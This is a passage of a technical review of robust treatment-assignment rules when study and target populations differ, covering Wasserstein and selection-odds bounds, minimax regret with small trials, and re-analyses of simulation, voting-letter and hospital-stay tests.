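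If outcomes can take any value, the radius ε is the most by which either the average treatment effect or the mean untreated outcome can differ between the study and the target. The paper uses the limit on untreated outcomes to choose ε for a business-training programme in Kenya. Average profits of untreated firms changed by about 13 Kenyan shillings a year, so the suggested value is ε ≈ 50 for a programme that starts four years after the experiment. That is slightly less than a third of the 157-shilling effect on profits after one year. But a difference in untreated outcomes gives only a minimum for ε, and at the depression clinic that minimum would be zero.

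Suppose first that only outcomes can change. The cheapest way to harm a rule is to reduce the outcomes people get under that rule. One unit of cost lowers one person's relevant outcome by at most one unit, so with V(π) for the rule's mean outcome in the study,

worst-case mean outcome = V(π) − ε.

Every rule loses the same amount, ε, so the ranking of rules does not change and ordinary policy learning already finds the max-min rule, with or without restrictions on its form. If rules are judged by their gain over treating no one, every rule that treats somebody still loses ε, but treating no one still has a gain of zero. The max-min gain rule is therefore the ordinary best rule if that rule's gain exceeds ε, and otherwise it treats no one. After weighting for age, the naive rule's forecast gain at the clinic is 0.04. The clinic lies within a radius of 0.06, and an analyst who allowed for that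 radius would correctly withhold the drug.

This result depends on using a set in which every treatment's outcomes can fall by the same amount, so it does not show that the naive rule is safe. In the earlier example, everyone scores 0.45 with the drug, while untreated scores are split between 0.20 and 0.80. The max-min rule gives the drug at Γ = 2, but with a Wasserstein set of any radius it withholds the drug, because both means fall by ε. To choose between the sets, the analyst has to decide whether the danger is a larger share of people who do badly untreated or a change that could reduce anyone's outcome.

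Kido's set can change the ranking because it applies the radius to each covariate group. The two approaches agree if outcomes have no lower limit. If they do, the worst mean for a group with mean m is

the larger of m − ε and the lowest possible outcome.

Suppose an employment programme has places for one of two equally large groups, and earnings cannot fall below zero.

| Group | Mean earnings without the programme | With the programme | Worst case without, ε = 300 | Worst case with, ε = 300 |
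|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 2,000 | 2,250 | 1,700 | 1,950 |

The naive choice is group A, whose members gain 300. In the worst case they gain only 100, because their untreated earnings can fall by at most 100. The robust choice is therefore B. With a single radius for the whole population, the worst case would apply A's unused allowance to B, and A would remain the better choice. An agency might reasonably reject the group-by-group version here, since it passes over the poorest people because their earnings can't fall much further.

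### People close to the treatment boundary

The constant penalty also disappears when covariates can change together with outcomes. Let h₀(x) be the distance from x to the nearest covariates that the rule leaves untreated, and h₁(x) the distance to the nearest that it treats. Adjaho and Christensen show that the worst-case mean is

max over η ≥ 1 of { E[min(Y(0) + η h₀(X), Y(1) + η h₁(X))] − ηε }.

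η is the penalty for each unit of distance. For a treated person, h₁ is zero, so the minimum compares leaving that person treated with moving them across the boundary and adding the penalty. Suppose a treated person gains 5 points from the treatment and is one unit from the boundary. Moving that person across uses one unit of distance and lowers their outcome by 5 points, five times as much as using the same distance to lower outcomes directly.

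A robust rule therefore keeps people with large treatment effects, good or bad, away from its boundary where possible. In one example, the naive rule has the same mean outcome in two populations. As ε grows from zero, its worst-case mean initially falls at a rate of 5 per unit of ε in the first population and 2.5 in the second. In the first, the naive rule eventually does worse than treating everyone or no one.

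The model suits cases where the relationship between covariates and outcomes may change. For example, a test score that used to identify pupils who need help may no longer do so after the test is revised. The model has two practical drawbacks. First, the analyst must put covariates and outcomes on a common scale, for example by deciding how many points of outcome a year of age is worth. Unless they already share comparable units, the paper recommends counting one standard deviation of a covariate as one standard deviation of the untreated outcome. Second, the worst case depends on how individual treatment effects are distributed, which cannot be learned from any trial. The analyst can therefore only bound the worst-case mean unless they make further assumptions.

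In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) analyse how to choose a Wasserstein radius for decisions in general. Their bound on the loss in the target has one term that shrinks as the worst-case set gets closer to the target and another that grows with the radius. They find that a worst-case set works well when the analyst knows the size of a shift but not its direction. If the direction is known but the size may be badly underestimated, it can be better to fix an acceptable loss and look for the decision whose loss rises most slowly beyond that level as the target moves away from the study population. Their applications are inventory problems, so it is unclear how well the comparison applies to treatment rules.

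### Limiting the odds of selection

Hatt and colleagues return to selection as the cause of the gap. With s for the share of the target population that entered the study, they limit the odds of selection given covariates, treatment and outcome to within a factor Γ of s/(1 − s). The weight on each participant must then lie between

s + (1 − s)/Γ and s + Γ(1 − s).

When selection is rare, these limits approach 1/Γ and Γ, so the set is close to the joint limit described above. If half of the target population took part, Γ = 2 allows weights only between 0.75 and 1.5.

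To find the worst case, the algorithm sorts participants by their estimated outcome under the rule and searches for the cut-off between high and low weights. It then improves the rule by solving a series of convex problems. For logistic rules, no step makes the worst-case value worse, though the procedure may stop at a rule that is not the best overall. If the true weights lie within the limits, the rule's performance in the target is guaranteed to be no worse than the estimated worst case, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

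The method's main attraction is that it requires very little information about the target. But the advice that an s of about one half is reasonable for a randomised study is wrong, because randomisation has no bearing on what share of the target population took part. If 1,000 of a million eligible people joined a trial, s is 0.001, and using one half would make the set far too small. The data-driven alternative sets both s and Γ from a covariate whose distribution in the target is known, such as age. Like benchmarking, it relies on unmeasured selection being no stronger than selection on that covariate.

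The choice of score also matters. If the score is an outcome predicted from covariates alone, all participants with the same covariates have the same score under the rule, so reweighting them cannot reveal unmeasured selection. For the younger patients on the depression drug, the worst case would stay at 0.50 for any Γ, although their actual mean at the clinic is 0.35. The guarantee covers such scores only if the outcome model is correct for the target population, which unmeasured selection gives reason to doubt. Scores that include the observed outcome avoid this problem, but random assignment makes them noisy, and the worst case can reflect that noise instead of differences between people.

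### Testing a covariate-adjusted rule

An analyst with good covariate data from the target may prefer to start with the covariate-adjusted estimate and then assess how wrong it could be. Liu and colleagues first make the usual assumption behind covariate weights, that outcomes given covariates are the same in the study and the target. Under this assumption, their estimate of a rule's mean outcome is unbiased if the outcome regressions are correct, or if the treatment probabilities and the sampling probabilities s(x) are both correct. They add a sensitivity analysis for targets where the assumption fails.

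A simple version of such an analysis supposes that the drug's effect on the clinic's younger patients is lower than in the trial by some amount δ. The naive rule's gain is then

0.4 × (0.10 − δ),

which reaches zero at δ = 0.10. Doctors can discuss δ in recovery points without having to think about selection probabilities. The actual δ is 0.15, so the rule does harm. The calculation gives no indication of whether a δ of 0.15 is likely, and a single δ for everyone would miss differences between groups.

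### Learning from differences between sites

With trials from several places, the analyst can model the features of each place directly. Boyarsky and colleagues write the mean outcome under treatment a as

E[Y(a) | X, C] = g_a(X) + Cᵀβ_a,

where X describes the person and C describes the site, including terms for interest rates and loan sizes in their microcredit example. The function g_a can take any form. The allowed targets are all those with coefficients β_a that fit the existing trials and satisfy restrictions chosen by the analyst.

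Their two-site example shows how the same trials can determine the effect at one new site but not at another. Suppose C contains an interest rate and a loan size, both in coded units. One trial took place at a site with values (0, 0) and the other at a site with values (1, 1), where the treatment effect was 1.2 higher. The trials therefore show that the two features together add 1.2, but not how much each one adds. At a new site with values (2, 2), the effect must be 2.4 higher than at the first site. At a site with values (1, 0), the effect could be anything. If the analyst assumes that neither feature changes the effect by more than 1 per unit, the increase at that site must lie between 0.2 and 1. The data would refute this assumption if the effects in the two trials differed by more than 2, because no pair of coefficients could then satisfy it.

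Other restrictions limit the sign of a coefficient or the size of interactions relative to direct effects. The authors recommend adding restrictions one at a time and reporting how each one changes the range. They did this for Bosnia and Morocco, predicting the effect of microcredit on household revenue in each country from six other experiments.

| | Bosnia | Morocco |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the site's difference outside the variation between the trials | 46% | 89% |
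| Reduction in width from assuming that dearer credit does not raise the benefit | 8.9% | 30.3% |
| Further reduction from limiting interactions and squared terms | 97.9% | 1.1% |
| Final range for the average effect | 37.1 to 127.3 | −1,653.1 to 4,763.4 |
| Estimate from the country's own experiment | 79.8 | 80.9 |

The two effects were almost equal, but the other trials were informative about only one of them. Even the Bosnian result is fragile. Allowing for sampling error widens the range to −1,069.6 to 1,407.0. In four of seven ways of splitting the data for estimation, no coefficients satisfied both the estimated equations and the restrictions. The narrow range also depends on requiring every interaction to be smaller than every direct effect, even those of unrelated features. Requiring each interaction to be smaller only than the direct effects of the features it combines leaves the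 sign of the effect undetermined.

The paper predicts average effects and does not derive a treatment rule, but its model can help an agency choose whom to treat. In the model, site features shift the effect by the same amount for every household, so the trials can show which households benefit more than others even when the overall level of the effect is unknown. That ranking is enough for an agency that must fill a fixed number of places, but an agency that can choose how many households to treat also needs the level. This reasoning fails if, say, high interest rates hurt new businesses more than established ones, because the model excludes interactions between household and site features.

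### Matching the model to the available knowledge

| What the analyst knows or can defend | Suitable model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly unmeasured traits affected selection among similar people | Γ within covariate groups | Excludes outcomes that never occurred in the study |
| How strongly all traits together affected selection, with no covariates from the target | Joint limit, or the odds limit of Hatt and colleagues | May protect only the groups with the worst outcomes |
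| The overall size of the difference, but not its form | KL ball | Radius is hard to interpret, and rare harms can multiply |
| Effects given covariates are stable, but the mix of people is unknown | Divergence ball on covariates | Adds nothing for an unrestricted rule |
| Different limits for covariates and outcomes | Factored set | Requires two radii |
| How many points, dollars or days outcomes could shift | Wasserstein set on outcomes | Often leaves the naive rule in place |
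| The link between covariates and outcomes may drift | Wasserstein set on covariates and outcomes | Requires a common scale and assumptions about individual effects |
| The target's covariates, and a plausible change in the effect | Covariate adjustment followed by a sensitivity analysis | The plausible change must come from outside the data |
| Results from several sites, and the features that distinguish them | Site-level model | Conclusions may depend on one restriction |

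## Choosing a treatment when the study is also small

So far we have treated the bounds as known, as if the study were very large. An analyst with a small trial has to estimate them, so the treatment rule must account for sampling error as well as selection bias. Computing the bounds first and then adding a margin for sampling error can lead to the wrong decision, because the two errors partly offset each other.

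### One estimate, two kinds of error

Let Y be the trial's estimate of the treatment effect, normally distributed around the true study effect μ with a known standard error s. The target effect is within k of μ, where k is the analyst's limit on selection bias. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is an average over repeated samples, and the worst case covers every study effect and every target effect within k of it.

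Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification*, give the solution:

- If k ≤ s√(π/2), which is about 1.25s, treat everyone when Y ≥ 0 and no one otherwise.
- If k is larger, treat the fraction Φ(Y/√(2k²/π − s²)), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

If outcomes on a recovery scale are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points and Γ = 1.2, the mean in each arm can move by 1.45 points, so the effect can move by k = 2.9. In a trial of 40 people, half of them treated, s is 3.16 and the cutoff is 4.0. Since k is below the cutoff, an estimate of +1 leads to treating everyone. In a trial of 400, s is 1 and the cutoff is 1.25, which is below k. The same estimate then leads to treating Φ(1/2.09), or 68 percent, of people.

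It seems perverse that the larger trial leads to the more hesitant decision. To see why it does, suppose the target effect is as high as it can be, μ + k. A rule that follows the sign of Y then has regret

(μ + k) Φ(−μ/s),

which is the lost benefit times the chance of a negative estimate. At μ = 0 this equals k/2. No rule can guarantee less than k/2, because a study effect of zero is compatible with target effects of both +k and −k, and the estimate has the same distribution in either case.

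The slope of the regret at μ = 0 is 1/2 − k/(s√(2π)), which is zero at the cutoff. If k is below the cutoff, the worst case is a positive study effect with an unlucky sample. If k is above it, the worst case is a slightly negative study effect with a positive target effect. The estimate from a precise trial will then usually have the same sign as the study effect, which is the wrong sign for the target.

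Adding normal noise with variance 2k²/π − s² to the estimate makes the slope zero again and lowers the worst-case regret to k/2. Treating the fraction given by the formula has the same expected result as following the sign of the noisy estimate. In the trial of 40, sampling error is already more than large enough, so no noise needs to be added.

### Estimated bounds near a tie

An analyst could instead put the estimated bounds into the minimax regret formula for known bounds. With an estimate of +1, the bounds are −1.9 and 3.9, and the formula gives a treatment share of 67 percent. That share is nearly right for the trial of 400. In the trial of 40, the formula adds a second hedge to the one sampling error already provides, whereas Stoye's rule would treat everyone.

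*Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified* (Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide, 2022) shows that plug-in rules can also perform poorly when a bound has a kink, as it does when the analyst takes the tightest of the limits from several trials. Suppose each of two trials gives an estimated lower bound of −3 points on the target effect, with a standard error of 1, and the upper bound is known to be +2.5. An analyst using the plug-in rule would withhold treatment, because the possible loss is 3 from treating and 2.5 from withholding. But the true lower bound is the higher of two uncertain numbers, and its average over the values that the data leave plausible is −2.44. The worst-case loss from treating is therefore 2.44 on average, which is less than the 2.5 from withholding.

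Their remedy follows the same steps:

1. Draw many plausible values of the study effects, from a bootstrap or a Bayesian posterior.
2. For each draw, compute the worst-case regret of every option.
3. Average over the draws and choose the option with the smallest average.

They tried this on 14 randomised studies of job training to decide whether to offer a programme to young people in Germany. They assumed that effects in two populations differ by at most a constant times the distance between the populations' characteristics. For young men, a US study gave the highest lower bound, −0.319, and a Brazilian study the next highest, −0.330. This gap is much smaller than the typical standard error of 0.034. The plug-in rule withheld the programme, while averaging recommended it. For young women, the bounds were further apart and both methods recommended the programme. Neither answer for the men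 is secure, because the constant had to be ten times higher than in an earlier analysis to keep the lower bound below the upper one.

The method requires an efficient estimator of the study effects and a way to compute worst-case regret for given effects. Christensen and colleagues prove that the method is optimal in large samples by a criterion that takes the worst case over target effects but averages over study effects. Any rule that behaves differently in large samples does worse by that criterion.

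The case for averaging depends heavily on accepting the criterion. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to exceed the highest true value. Correcting for that bias would lower the bound, but averaging raises it. The averaging rule also gives every nearby study effect equal weight. With a single estimate and a constant k, it bases the choice only on the sign of Y, however large k is, because it excludes randomised choices.

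With one trial and continuous outcomes, the Γ bounds have no such kinks, and averaging should change little. The method matters most when an analyst combines sites.

### Rules for several estimates

*Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (Yata, 2021) extends Stoye's exact solution to many estimates at once. The estimates must be normal with known variances, and the set of possible effects must be convex and symmetric. Symmetry means that reversing every sign in a possible pattern of effects gives another possible pattern, which rules out, for example, assuming that the treatment cannot do harm.

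Yata looks for the hardest pair of opposite patterns, where a wrong choice matters a lot but the data barely distinguish the two. A rule that is optimal for that pair is optimal for the whole problem. The rule computes a single weighted sum of the estimates and either chooses the treatment by the sum's sign or randomises, depending on how wide the bounds are relative to the sampling error.

A programme in Burkina Faso had built schools in 132 villages that scored above a cut-off. Yata used the rule to decide whether to build in the top 20 percent of the villages that scored below it. No village below the cut-off had received a school, so the decision depended on an assumed limit on how fast average enrolment could change with the score. Over the plausible range of that limit, the decision under the rule was not to build, because the schools would not be worth their cost.

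*Local Asymptotics* deals with data that are only approximately normal. If k stays fixed while the sample grows, sampling error becomes negligible and too many rules look equally good. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore let k shrink in proportion to 1/√n, which keeps sampling error and selection bias comparable. They do this to approximate a study of a given size, and it doesn't imply that recruiting more people reduces selection bias. They conclude that the analyst can use the normal rule with an efficient estimate in place of Y and an estimated standard error in place of s. The result covers parametric models with smooth bounds, and also some bounds with kinks if the possible effects are symmetric. They recommend the plug-in rule when the study is so large that only selection bias matters.

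### Rules that ignore the data

In Stoye's original version, as Opocher presents it, effects lie between −1 and 1, and the target effect lies within b of aμ, where a is at most 1. When a = 1, b is the k used above. Once b reaches 1, a study effect of zero is compatible with every possible target effect, and the rule then treats half of the population whatever the trial found. This keeps regret to at most one half, and no rule that uses the data can guarantee less.

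Max-min leads to ignoring the data under much weaker conditions. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* proves that if the status quo's outcome is known and the treatment might be harmful, never treating is a max-min rule. Any rule that treats after a good result will sometimes treat when the effect is negative, so its worst case is below the status quo. The max-min rules in the earlier sections avoid this because they take the study's outcomes as given and apply the worst case only to the target population.

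Covariates can also leave a rule with no data to use. Stoye (2009), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, shows that if nothing limits how much outcomes can differ between covariate groups, the minimax regret rule chooses each group's treatment using only that group's data. If a trial records age in days and income in dollars, almost every future patient belongs to a group with no participants. In the 2012 paper, Stoye calls this consequence "pathological" and limits how much a covariate can change the outcome distribution.

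With such a limit, data from one group can help choose the treatment for another. Suppose the effect changes by at most 0.1 points per year of age, and a trial among 40-year-olds gives an estimate of +1 with a standard error of 1. For 50-year-olds, k is 1, which is below the cutoff of 1.25, so the rule treats all of them. For 60-year-olds, k is 2, which is above the cutoff, and the rule treats 79 percent of them.

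*Decision Theory* considers a policymaker who has results from several trials in other countries. If the nearest trial is close enough to the target, the optimal rule combines it with others, giving more weight to trials that are closer or more precise. If the nearest trial is beyond a cutoff distance, the optimal rules that the paper derives use only that trial. In one of the paper's examples, the nearest trial is at a distance of 7.5 and has a standard error of 3.9. The rule gives no weight to another trial at a distance of 7.9 with a standard error of only 2.4, which a policymaker would have trouble justifying in public.

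### Objections to randomising and to the worst case

Officials may find it impractical or unfair to treat a random 68 percent of identical people. The need to randomise isn't peculiar to the normal model, since Stoye (2007), in *Minimax Regret Treatment Choice with Finite Samples and Missing Outcome Data*, found that missing outcomes also call for randomising, in that case between two rules. But when k is above the cutoff, infinitely many rules have the same worst-case regret, and some randomise less often than others. *Decision Theory* derives the one that, within a broad class, randomises over the narrowest range of estimates. It treats no one if Y is below −ρ, everyone if Y is above ρ, and the fraction (Y + ρ)/(2ρ) in between, where ρ is the positive solution of

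ρ = k(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/s)).

In the trial of 400, ρ is 2.9. The rule treats 67 percent of people when the estimate is +1 and everyone when it is +3, whereas Stoye's formula would treat 92 percent at +3. The rule never randomises when the estimated bounds agree on the sign of the effect.

A decision-maker who refuses to randomise can follow the sign of the estimate. This raises the worst-case regret in the trial of 400 from 1.45 to 1.67 points, an increase many would accept. Searching for the best rule that doesn't randomise doesn't solve the problem, because such a rule can use the data to imitate randomisation, for example by treating if the third decimal of the estimate is even.

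The other objection is that the worst case may be far-fetched. For the trial of 400, the worst case in Stoye's formula is a study effect of exactly zero combined with the largest permitted selection bias. An estimate of +3 is three standard errors from zero, yet the formula leaves 8 percent untreated. Opocher explains that a minimax guarantee applies to a procedure chosen before anyone sees the data, not to the recommendation from a particular sample. That suits an agency that must commit to a rule in a trial protocol. Someone deciding after the results are in has more reason to prefer the averaging method of Christensen and colleagues, which takes the worst case only over selection.

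A decision-maker who doesn't judge rules by their worst case needs some other criterion. Statisticians usually begin by discarding any rule that another rule beats or matches in every possible situation, but *Decision Theory* proves that this eliminates no rules in these normal models under partial identification. Even a rule that treats only when the estimate is very negative remains.

### Confidence intervals around the bounds

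A 95 percent confidence interval for the target effect extends k + 1.96s on either side of the estimate. With 400 participants and an estimate of +1, it runs from −3.9 to 5.9. Selection accounts for 2.9 points on each side (k) and sampling error for 2.0 (1.96s). Recruiting ten times as many participants would cut the sampling error part to 0.6 and leave the selection part unchanged. An analyst should report the two parts separately, because a reader who sees only a wide interval may think a larger trial would make it narrow.

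An interval that includes zero is a poor reason to withhold treatment unless wrongly treating people is much worse than wrongly leaving them untreated. Opocher cites Tetenov's calculation that, in trials without selection bias, adopting a treatment only if it passes a one-sided 5 percent test is the minimax regret rule for someone who weights regret from mistaken adoption about 102 times as heavily as regret from mistaken rejection. For a 1 percent test, the factor is about 970.

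Confidence intervals can still support a guarantee. Andrews and Chen, whose 2025 work Opocher reviews, choose the option with the best worst case inside the confidence set and report its largest possible regret within that set. In the example, they would keep the status quo and report with 95 percent confidence that its regret is at most 5.9 points. A regulator may find this bound more useful than a fraction to treat, although the choice is as cautious as any max-min choice.

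### More participants or more representative ones

The table shows the worst-case regret, in points on the recovery scale, for trials of three sizes.

| Participants | Γ = 1, following the sign | Γ = 1.2, best rule | Γ = 1.2, following the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.54 | 1.49 | 1.49 |
| 400 | 0.17 | 1.45 | 1.67 |
| 4,000 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 2.27 |

Without selection bias, enrolling a hundred times as many participants cuts the worst-case regret to a tenth. At Γ = 1.2, the best rule's worst-case regret reaches its floor of k/2 at about 74 participants, and enrolling more cannot lower it. It reaches the floor at about 270 participants when Γ = 1.1 and about 1,040 when Γ = 1.05. If the decision-maker always follows the sign of the estimated effect, a larger trial increases the worst-case regret, because with less sampling error, bias leads to the wrong choice more often.

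Extra participants help when the study effect is large enough to determine the sign of the target effect. If the study effect is +5, every target effect within 2.9 points of that is positive. A trial of 40 participants would still give a negative estimate about 6 percent of the time, while a trial of 400 almost never would.

Reducing k can lower worst-case regret far more than reducing s. If better recruitment brought Γ down to 1.05, worst-case regret would be 0.55 for a trial of 100 people and 0.95 for a trial of 20. At Γ = 1.2, it is at least 1.45 however large the trial. These figures assume that the standard deviation is known and that recruitment did improve, which the trial's own data cannot confirm. Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg (2016), in *Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity*, likewise conclude that decisions about other populations remain subjective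 even with large samples.

A trial's budget can also pay for measuring more about each participant, which lowers k if the new covariates explain selection and the analyst can record them in the target population too. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples* (Opocher, 2026) studies a similar budget problem with cash grants to small businesses in rural India, where fellow entrepreneurs ranked each owner's business skill. With a small budget, it was better to use two rankers per owner instead of five and spend the savings on a larger sample. That analysis assumes that the study and target populations are the same, so a larger sample keeps reducing regret. When selection bias sets a floor on regret, the case for spending on measurement or recruitment is stronger.

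## What tests of robust rules have shown

Researchers have tested robust treatment rules mainly on target populations they built themselves, by simulation or by resampling real data. This lets them compute the right answer, but they also choose the size and direction of the gap between the study and target populations, and the results depend heavily on both.

### One covariate and a hidden trait

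In the simplest simulation by Lei and colleagues, each person has one covariate x, spread evenly between −3 and 3, and may have a hidden trait. Treatment raises the outcome by 1.5 for people without the trait. For people with the trait and a positive x, treatment changes the outcome by 1.5 − 5x, so it harms them when x exceeds 0.3. In the study population, 20 percent have the trait, so the average effect at a positive x is 1.5 − x. The naive rule therefore treats everyone with x below 1.5, or 75 percent of people.

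The table shows each rule's mean outcome as the trait becomes rarer or more common in the target. Treating no one scores zero throughout. The minimax regret row was recalculated from the closed form, and the other rows are scores Lei and colleagues report for rules computed from the known distributions.

| Rule | 10% have the trait | 20% (as in the study) | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.035 | 0.937 | 0.654 | 0.278 |
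| Max-min, Γ = 2 | 0.899 | 0.881 | 0.824 | 0.749 |
| Max-min, Γ = 4 | 0.850 | 0.844 | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Gain over treating no one, Γ = 2 | 0.894 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.755 |
| Gain over treating everyone, Γ = 2 | 1.126 | 0.760 | −0.358 | −1.875 |
| Minimax regret, Γ = 2 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The last column favors max-min most strongly, but that target lies far outside the set the rule was designed for. Γ = 2 allows the trait to be at most twice as common as in the study, so at most 40 percent of the target can have it. A target where 90 percent have the trait requires Γ = 8, because the share without it falls from 80 percent in the study to 10 percent in the target. At 40 percent, the naive rule scores 0.75 and the max-min rule 0.84. Most of the difference at 90 percent arises because the shift continues in the direction that the rule happens to guard against.

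Max-min at Γ = 2 scores higher than the naive rule once more than about 28 percent of the target have the trait. It scores 0.056 lower than the naive rule if the target matches the study, and 0.136 lower if the trait is rarer than in the study. A much cruder rule that treats only people with x below zero scores 0.75 in every one of these targets, because the trait has no effect among those people. An analyst who knew that could, without choosing Γ, match the score max-min gets when 90 percent of the target have the trait.

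RU regression learned rules close to the computed ones. For max-min at Γ = 2, its average scores over six simulated datasets were within 0.01 of those in the table. But each dataset had only one covariate, and it had 20,000 people for training and another 10,000 for early stopping, far more than most trials enroll.

### A guarantee that allowed a disaster

When 90 percent of people have the trait, the gain rule with a treat-everyone baseline treats everyone and scores −1.875, although treating no one would score zero. This result is consistent with the rule's guarantee, which is only that people do no worse than if everyone were treated.

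The rule withholds treatment from a group only if treatment is certain to do harm there. At x = 3 the average effect in the study is −1.5, but at Γ = 2 the trait could be half as common in the target population, which would make the effect about zero. With the ordinary spread of outcomes included, the effect could be positive or negative even at x = 3. Lei and colleagues write that this rule never departs from its baseline when Γ exceeds 1, but the only such values they tested were 2, 3 and 4. By their formula, the rule would still withhold treatment from people with x above 2.4 at Γ = 1.5, and would match its baseline only once Γ reached about 1.8.

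### The minimax regret rule moves the other way

Lei and colleagues report, with some surprise, that the minimax regret rule treats a larger share of people than the naive rule as Γ increases, but their closed form gives the opposite result.

Outcomes here are measured relative to the untreated mean at each x. At Γ = 2 and for x well above zero, the treated mean lies between about 1.44 − 2x and 1.59 − 0.5x, and the untreated mean lies between −0.11 and 0.11. The midpoints of these ranges are 1.52 − 1.25x and 0, so the rule stops treating at x = 1.21, and the share treated falls from 75 to 70 percent. At Γ = 4, the cutoff is 0.75 and the share treated is about 63 percent.

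This is expected because the outcomes are skewed, with a minority of treated people doing very badly. A swapped quantile might explain the published text. Using Γ/(Γ + 1) instead of 1/(Γ + 1) in the formula would move the cutoff to about 2.9 at Γ = 2, and the rule would then treat nearly everyone. This is only a guess, and the same error cannot have affected the gain rule, whose reported scores fit the correct quantile.

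The max-min results contain a smaller discrepancy. At Γ = 2, the closed form gives a cutoff of 0.77, but the reported scores correspond to a cutoff of about 0.67. The correct rule would score about 0.92 with 10 percent affected and 0.72 with 90 percent. The reported scores for Γ = 3 and Γ = 4 agree with the formula, and the correction does not change the overall pattern of results.

### Ten covariates and a naive rule that was not naive

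A second simulation has ten covariates, three of which affect how harmful treatment is for people with the trait. Treatment again adds 1.5, but for people with the trait, this effect is reduced by twice the sum of those three covariates when the sum is positive. As before, 20 percent of the study population has the trait. The correct rules have no published scores for this simulation, but the data model is simple enough to calculate them.

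| Rule | 10% have the trait | 20% (as in the study) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned naive rule, reported | 1.249 | 1.007 | −0.701 |
| Treat everyone, calculated | 1.26 | 1.01 | −0.69 |
| Correct naive rule, calculated | 1.20 | 1.07 | 0.16 |
| Learned max-min rule, Γ = 2, reported | 1.099 | 1.030 | 0.563 |
| Correct max-min rule, Γ = 2, calculated | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.70 |

The learned naive rule scores the same as treating everyone. The correct naive rule would have withheld treatment from 11 percent of people and scored better in the study population. The comparison at 90 percent therefore overstates the robust rule's advantage. With correctly computed rules, max-min's advantage at Γ = 2 is about 0.55, less than half of the reported 1.26.

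The gain rule in this simulation has a baseline that treats people whose first covariate is zero or less. At Γ = 2, the gain rule's reported scores match those of the learned naive rule in every column, including the standard deviations. Lei and colleagues observe that the gain rule does not depart from the naive rule. More likely, both networks learned to treat everyone, although by the closed form the gain rule should leave about 24 percent of people untreated.

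The max-min rule was also less cautious than it should have been. Gradient ascent may have converged on treating everyone because the value functions used in training are not concave for positive outcomes, but the published results are not enough to confirm this. Including a constant rule in the results table would have revealed the problem, whatever its cause.

### Voting letters

The closest thing to a field test of these rules is the experiment with letters sent before Michigan's 2006 primary. Lei and colleagues over-represented past voters in the study and hid the variable for past voting. They trained the rules on about 62,000 people, used 41,000 for early stopping and evaluated the rules on 126,000.

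The last column of the table is calculated from the reported turnout and the share of people who would get a letter.

| Rule | Turnout in the target | Share sent a letter | Extra votes per 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 31.1% | 66% | 6.9 |
| Max-min, Γ = 1.1 | 32.7% | 87% | 7.1 |
| Max-min, Γ = 1.2 or more | 33.8% | 100% | 7.2 |
| Gain over no letters, Γ = 1.1 | 29.3% | 44% | 6.4 |
| Gain over no letters, Γ = 1.2 | 27.8% | 25% | 5.1 |
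| Gain over no letters, Γ = 1.3 | 27.1% | 15% | 3.5 |
| Gain over no letters, Γ = 1.5 | 26.5% | 0% | – |

The gain rule with a treat-everyone baseline sends everyone a letter at each Γ, so it also reaches 33.8 percent. Since no rule beats that figure, the best policy in the test was one that needed no data on individuals. (The outcome ignores postage. With a cost per letter, mailing everyone might not come first.)

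Robustness cannot explain why max-min seems to beat the naive rule, because the two exact rules are identical for yes-or-no outcomes. In any group where turnout is below 52 percent in both arms, the correct auxiliary value at Γ = 1.1 is zero, and the RU loss is the naive loss divided by Γ. Since Γ is a constant, the two training losses also have their minimum at the same place.

The change from 66 to 100 percent must therefore come from estimation. The letter raised turnout by about 7.9 percentage points among the people the naive rule left out, compared with 6.9 among those it selected. If the rule had selected the people who respond best, the effect would have been larger in the selected group. Hidden selection could have reversed the order of the two groups between study and target, but noise is a simpler explanation, particularly as only one person in six got the letter.

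A different problem with the gain rule is that, as Γ rises, the people it selects for letters respond less and less in absolute terms. At Γ = 1.3, the letter raises turnout by roughly 3.5 points among the 15 percent of people selected and by about 7.9 points among the rest. This happens because the rule uses the bounds to select the people for whom a gain is most certain, who need not be the people who gain most. When turnout is low, a gain is certain only if the letter multiplies turnout by at least Γ², or 1.69. An increase from 5 to 8.5 percent qualifies, but one from 30 to 38 percent does not.

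The text accompanying these results contradicts the table. According to the text, the max-min rule and the gain rule over universal treatment both treat a smaller share of people as Γ rises. In the table, the max-min rule treats a larger share, and the gain rule over universal treatment stays at 100 percent. Only the gain rule over no treatment treats a smaller share, so the text probably names the wrong rules. Lei and colleagues also attribute the lack of change above Γ = 1.5 to ties in yes-or-no outcomes, but a simpler explanation is that every rule treats either everyone or no one by that point.

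### Hospital stays and survey answers

Sahoo and colleagues test predictions, so their results show how well RU regression handles biased selection but not whether it chooses treatments well. In one simulation, 20 percent of the training population have a hidden trait, as in the treatment simulations. When 90 percent of the target population have the trait, the mean squared error is 34.9 for ordinary regression, 24.0 for RU regression at Γ = 2 and 18.1 at Γ = 16, compared with 6.3 for a model trained on the target itself. When only 10 percent of the target have the trait, RU regression does worse than ordinary regression, with errors of 10.1 at Γ = 2 and 13.6 at Γ = 16, compared with 6.9.

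The hospital test uses MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from one American hospital. The models predict how long patients stay from measurements taken in the first 24 hours, and the data include only stays of up to ten days. Sahoo and colleagues again created the bias themselves. They made two biased training populations by resampling the records with weights computed from the distribution of stay lengths, and used the original population as the target. As they raised Γ from 2 to 16, error in the target fell and error in the training population rose. The errors changed much less with a version that limits selection on covariates and outcomes jointly.

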